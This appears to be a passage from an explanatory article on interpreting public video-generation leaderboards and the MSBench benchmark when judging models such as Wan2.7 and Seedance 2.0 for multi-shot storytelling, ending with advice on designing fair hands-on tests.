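$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-50/400}}\approx0.57$$

Seedance should therefore win about 57 of every 100 comparisons with Wan2.7, and lose 43.

A common method for calculating scores from votes, the Bradley–Terry model, finds the scores that would make the recorded votes most likely. If there were only two models and one had won 57 of 100 comparisons, the gap would be $400\log_{10}(57/43)$, or about 49 points. With 51 models, the method fits all the scores together, so it can estimate the gap between two models that rarely met but faced many of the same opponents.

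Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so each leaderboard can use any baseline. Artificial Analysis appears to fix an older model, Seedance 1.5 pro, at 1,000 on its boards with sound. Wan2.7's 1,085 there and its 1,429 on Arena are therefore on different scales, so the higher number doesn't mean a better result.

Converted into win rates, the gaps look like this:

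| Opponent | Leaderboard | Opponent's lead over Wan2.7 | Expected share of votes for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 4.0 | Arena, December | 69 | 60% |
| Wan3.0 | Arena, December | 54 | 58% |
| Seedance 2.0 | Arena, December | 50 | 57% |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Arena, December | 14 | 52% |
| Seedance 2.0 | Artificial Analysis, August | 107 | 65% |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Artificial Analysis, August | 0 | 50% |
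| Kling 3.0 | Artificial Analysis, August | −14 | 48% |
| Wan2.6 | Artificial Analysis, August | −192 | 25% |

Ranks can exaggerate the differences between models. On Arena's image-to-video board, Wan2.7 is 13 places below the leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, but would win about 39% of comparisons between the two. Its lead over Kling 3.0 on Artificial Analysis is probably real, since the two models' ranges of plausible ranks don't overlap, but few users would notice an advantage of two votes in a hundred.

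Scores also change over time, even when a model presumably stays the same. Seedance 2.0 had 1,449 on Arena's image-to-video board in April and 1,479 in December. Comparing two models on one board on the same day is safer than tracking one model's score across months. Artificial Analysis has since started a new version of its image-to-video board, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, where Wan3.0 has 1,127 ±16. That score shouldn't be compared with Wan2.7's 1,085 from August.

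### What the voters see

According to Arena, visitors write their own prompt, with or without an uploaded image, and get back two videos from anonymous models. They can write a five-shot script but aren't asked to, and Arena doesn't report how many do.

Artificial Analysis shows voters two videos made from the same prompt or input image and has them choose one. The voting page has no separate question about faces, voices or the order of events.

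Neither organization states the clip length in these descriptions, but their listed prices allow an estimate. Dividing Arena's median cost per video by Artificial Analysis's price per minute gives 10 seconds for Seedance 2.0 and 8 seconds for Grok Imagine Video. Wan2.7 costs $0.80 per video on Arena's image-to-video board and $9 per minute at 1080p, which works out to about 5 seconds. If Arena uses 720p and the discount for 720p is the same as in Beijing, the clips last about 9 seconds. Either way, they are probably well short of Wan2.7's 15-second maximum.

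Arena has three video boards, for text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing, but none for reference-to-video. This means Arena doesn't test the model that Alibaba recommends for keeping characters consistent with several portraits and voice recordings as input. Image-to-video voters may notice if a person stops looking like the opening frame, but they can't judge how well a model follows five references across several shots.

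Voters also judge each clip alone, without seeing a second clip meant to continue it, so the rankings provide no evidence of how well clips join in a one-minute story.

### What a rank can tell about cuts

Wan2.7 may divide a video into shots even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so some voters will see cuts and can penalize a face that changes at one of them. But a single vote combines that judgment with others. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists visual quality, realistic motion, coherence over time and adherence to the prompt among the things that an Arena vote combines. The description is fair, though ByteDance had good reason to praise the leaderboard, since its model was in first place at the time.

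A rough calculation shows how easily an advantage in consistency could disappear. Suppose one comparison in ten involves a video with several shots. Model A keeps its characters more consistent than model B and wins 60% of those comparisons, while the two are equally good at everything else. Model A's overall win rate is

$$0.1\times0.60+0.9\times0.50=0.51$$

If one in ten arena comparisons involves multi-shot video, and model A wins 60% of those and half of the rest, its overall win rate is 51%. That gives it a lead of about 7 points, less than the ±8 interval on Wan2.7's score at Artificial Analysis. If model A won 70% of the multi-shot comparisons, its lead would still be only 14 points. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, but an advantage in multi-shot video has little effect on the overall score whenever most prompts produce a single shot.

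Seedance 2.0's 50-point lead over Wan2.7 could come from sharper pictures, better movement or more appealing faces, even if the two models are equally consistent. The evidence that Seedance keeps layouts steadier across shots comes from MSAVBench.

### Good looks and multi-shot control

*MSBench* gives a reason to be careful with any ranking that rewards visual appeal. Huang and colleagues scored each video's composition, lighting and color, then compared those scores with the systems' overall results. The rank correlation was 0.08, so the attractiveness of a system's videos barely predicted how well it did overall.

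These five systems, with Wan2.6 in place of the untested Wan2.7, show the pattern. Both scores are out of 100:

| System | Aesthetic score | Overall multi-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| Jimeng 3.0 Pro | 97.5 | 68.9 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 96.8 | 60.0 |
| Wan2.6 | 96.3 | 71.1 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 93.5 | 79.6 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.8 | 71.0 |

Wan2.6 and Sora 2 Pro had nearly the same overall score, although Sora's videos were the least attractive of the 14 systems' and Wan2.6's were among the most attractive. VideoGen-of-Thought, a research system that generates its shots independently, made beautiful individual shots but was the worst at keeping people, objects and backgrounds consistent.

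The near-zero correlation is somewhat surprising because the aesthetic score is a small part of the overall score, which should raise the correlation. But with only 14 systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 by a standard approximation, so a moderate link is still possible. The aesthetic score also comes from a program, and its ranking of the systems correlated at only 0.51 with human ratings of the same quality. What people find attractive could be more closely related to multi-shot control than the program's scores suggest.

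Wan2.6 makes attractive videos, but its detailed results show that it is much weaker at keeping faces consistent than at keeping other details the same. In the videos where Huang and colleagues could compare shots, it scored 94.9 for preserving the shape, colors and clothing of people and objects, the highest of all 14 systems. It scored only 59.9 for facial consistency, against 78.3 for Seedance 2.0, and a third of its videos couldn't be scored for faces. On a separate set of 15-second scripts, Wan2.6 scored 77.1 overall, close to Seedance's 79.2, but trailed it by 9 points in cross-shot consistency.

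None of this makes the public leaderboards useless for choosing a multi-shot model, since voters respond to more than looks. Six systems appear both in *MSBench* and on the Artificial Analysis text-to-video board with sound from about June. Their two rankings correlate at about 0.81:

| System | Artificial Analysis score | *MSBench* overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,211 | 79.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 | 71.1 |
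| Kling 3.0 | 1,093 | 74.3 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 | 71.0 |
| Wan2.6 | 1,029 | 71.1 |
| Kling 2.6 | 982 | 53.9 |

Seedance 2.0 leads both lists and Kling 2.6 is last on both, probably because newer models tend to be better at many things at once. The middle of the list is less informative. Voters would prefer Veo 3.1 to Wan2.6 about 59% of the time, but the two tied in *MSBench*. With only six systems, the correlation is also very uncertain. A leaderboard can help a user exclude models that are far behind, but it can't settle a choice between Wan2.7 and a close competitor for a multi-shot story.

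People's votes can measure multi-shot quality when the prompts call for multiple shots. Huang and colleagues had three annotators compare 540 pairs of videos, each pair made from the same multi-shot script, and choose the better one overall. The ranking of systems from those votes correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark's own ranking. The annotators were computer vision researchers with some training for the task, so they may have paid more attention to cuts than ordinary leaderboard visitors would. Still, the result suggests that adding a category for multi-shot prompts could make a public leaderboard much more useful for judging storytelling.

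### What a hands-on test needs to show

A reviewer or film-maker who tries Wan2.7 can check details that leaderboards don't show, such as whether a courier's broken umbrella stays broken from one shot to the next. How reliable the result is depends mainly on how many attempts the reviewer made and whether they published all of them.

If Wan2.7 kept the courier consistent in only 30% of clips, a reviewer who made five clips and published the best one would still have an 83% chance of showing a success ($1-0.7^5$). Viewers would have no way of knowing about the failures. A reviewer who looked for an amusing mistake could make a good model look bad in the same way.

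Even complete results from a small test leave a lot of uncertainty. If all ten clips in a test were consistent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% with 95% confidence. At that rate, all four clips in a four-clip story would be consistent on the first attempt only about 30% of the time ($0.74^4$).

The definition of success matters as much as the number of attempts. In the *Seedance 2.0* report, ByteDance's evaluators rated videos from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as usable and 4 or more as satisfactory. For following the prompt, 58.9% of Kling 3.0's videos were usable but only 21.5% were satisfactory. Reviewers could therefore conclude from the same videos that Kling usually worked or usually disappointed, depending on which threshold they used. ByteDance was testing its own product and didn't include a Wan model in the text-to-video comparison, so these scores don't measure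 Wan2.7's performance.

A useful hands-on test of Wan2.7 would therefore publish:

- the full prompt and any reference files
- every output, including the failures
- the model's dated version, and whether prompt rewriting was on
- what counted as a failure, decided before generating anything

If a test compares two models on 20 pairs of videos, the margin of error on the win rate is about 22 percentage points, so only a very one-sided result would mean much. It takes about 200 pairs to bring the margin down to 7 points, the size of Seedance 2.0's advantage over Wan2.7 on Arena.

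Counting specific failures is more practical for one person. Twenty 15-second clips with five shots each contain up to 80 cuts and cost 180 yuan at Alibaba's Beijing price for 720p. The reviewer can check each cut for errors in face, clothing, layout, object state and voice, with the models' names hidden if there is a second model to compare. Cuts from the same clip aren't independent, because a clip that starts badly may stay bad, so 80 cuts give less information than 80 separate tests. The counts would still show which kind of error Wan2.7 makes most often, which a single vote between two videos can't.
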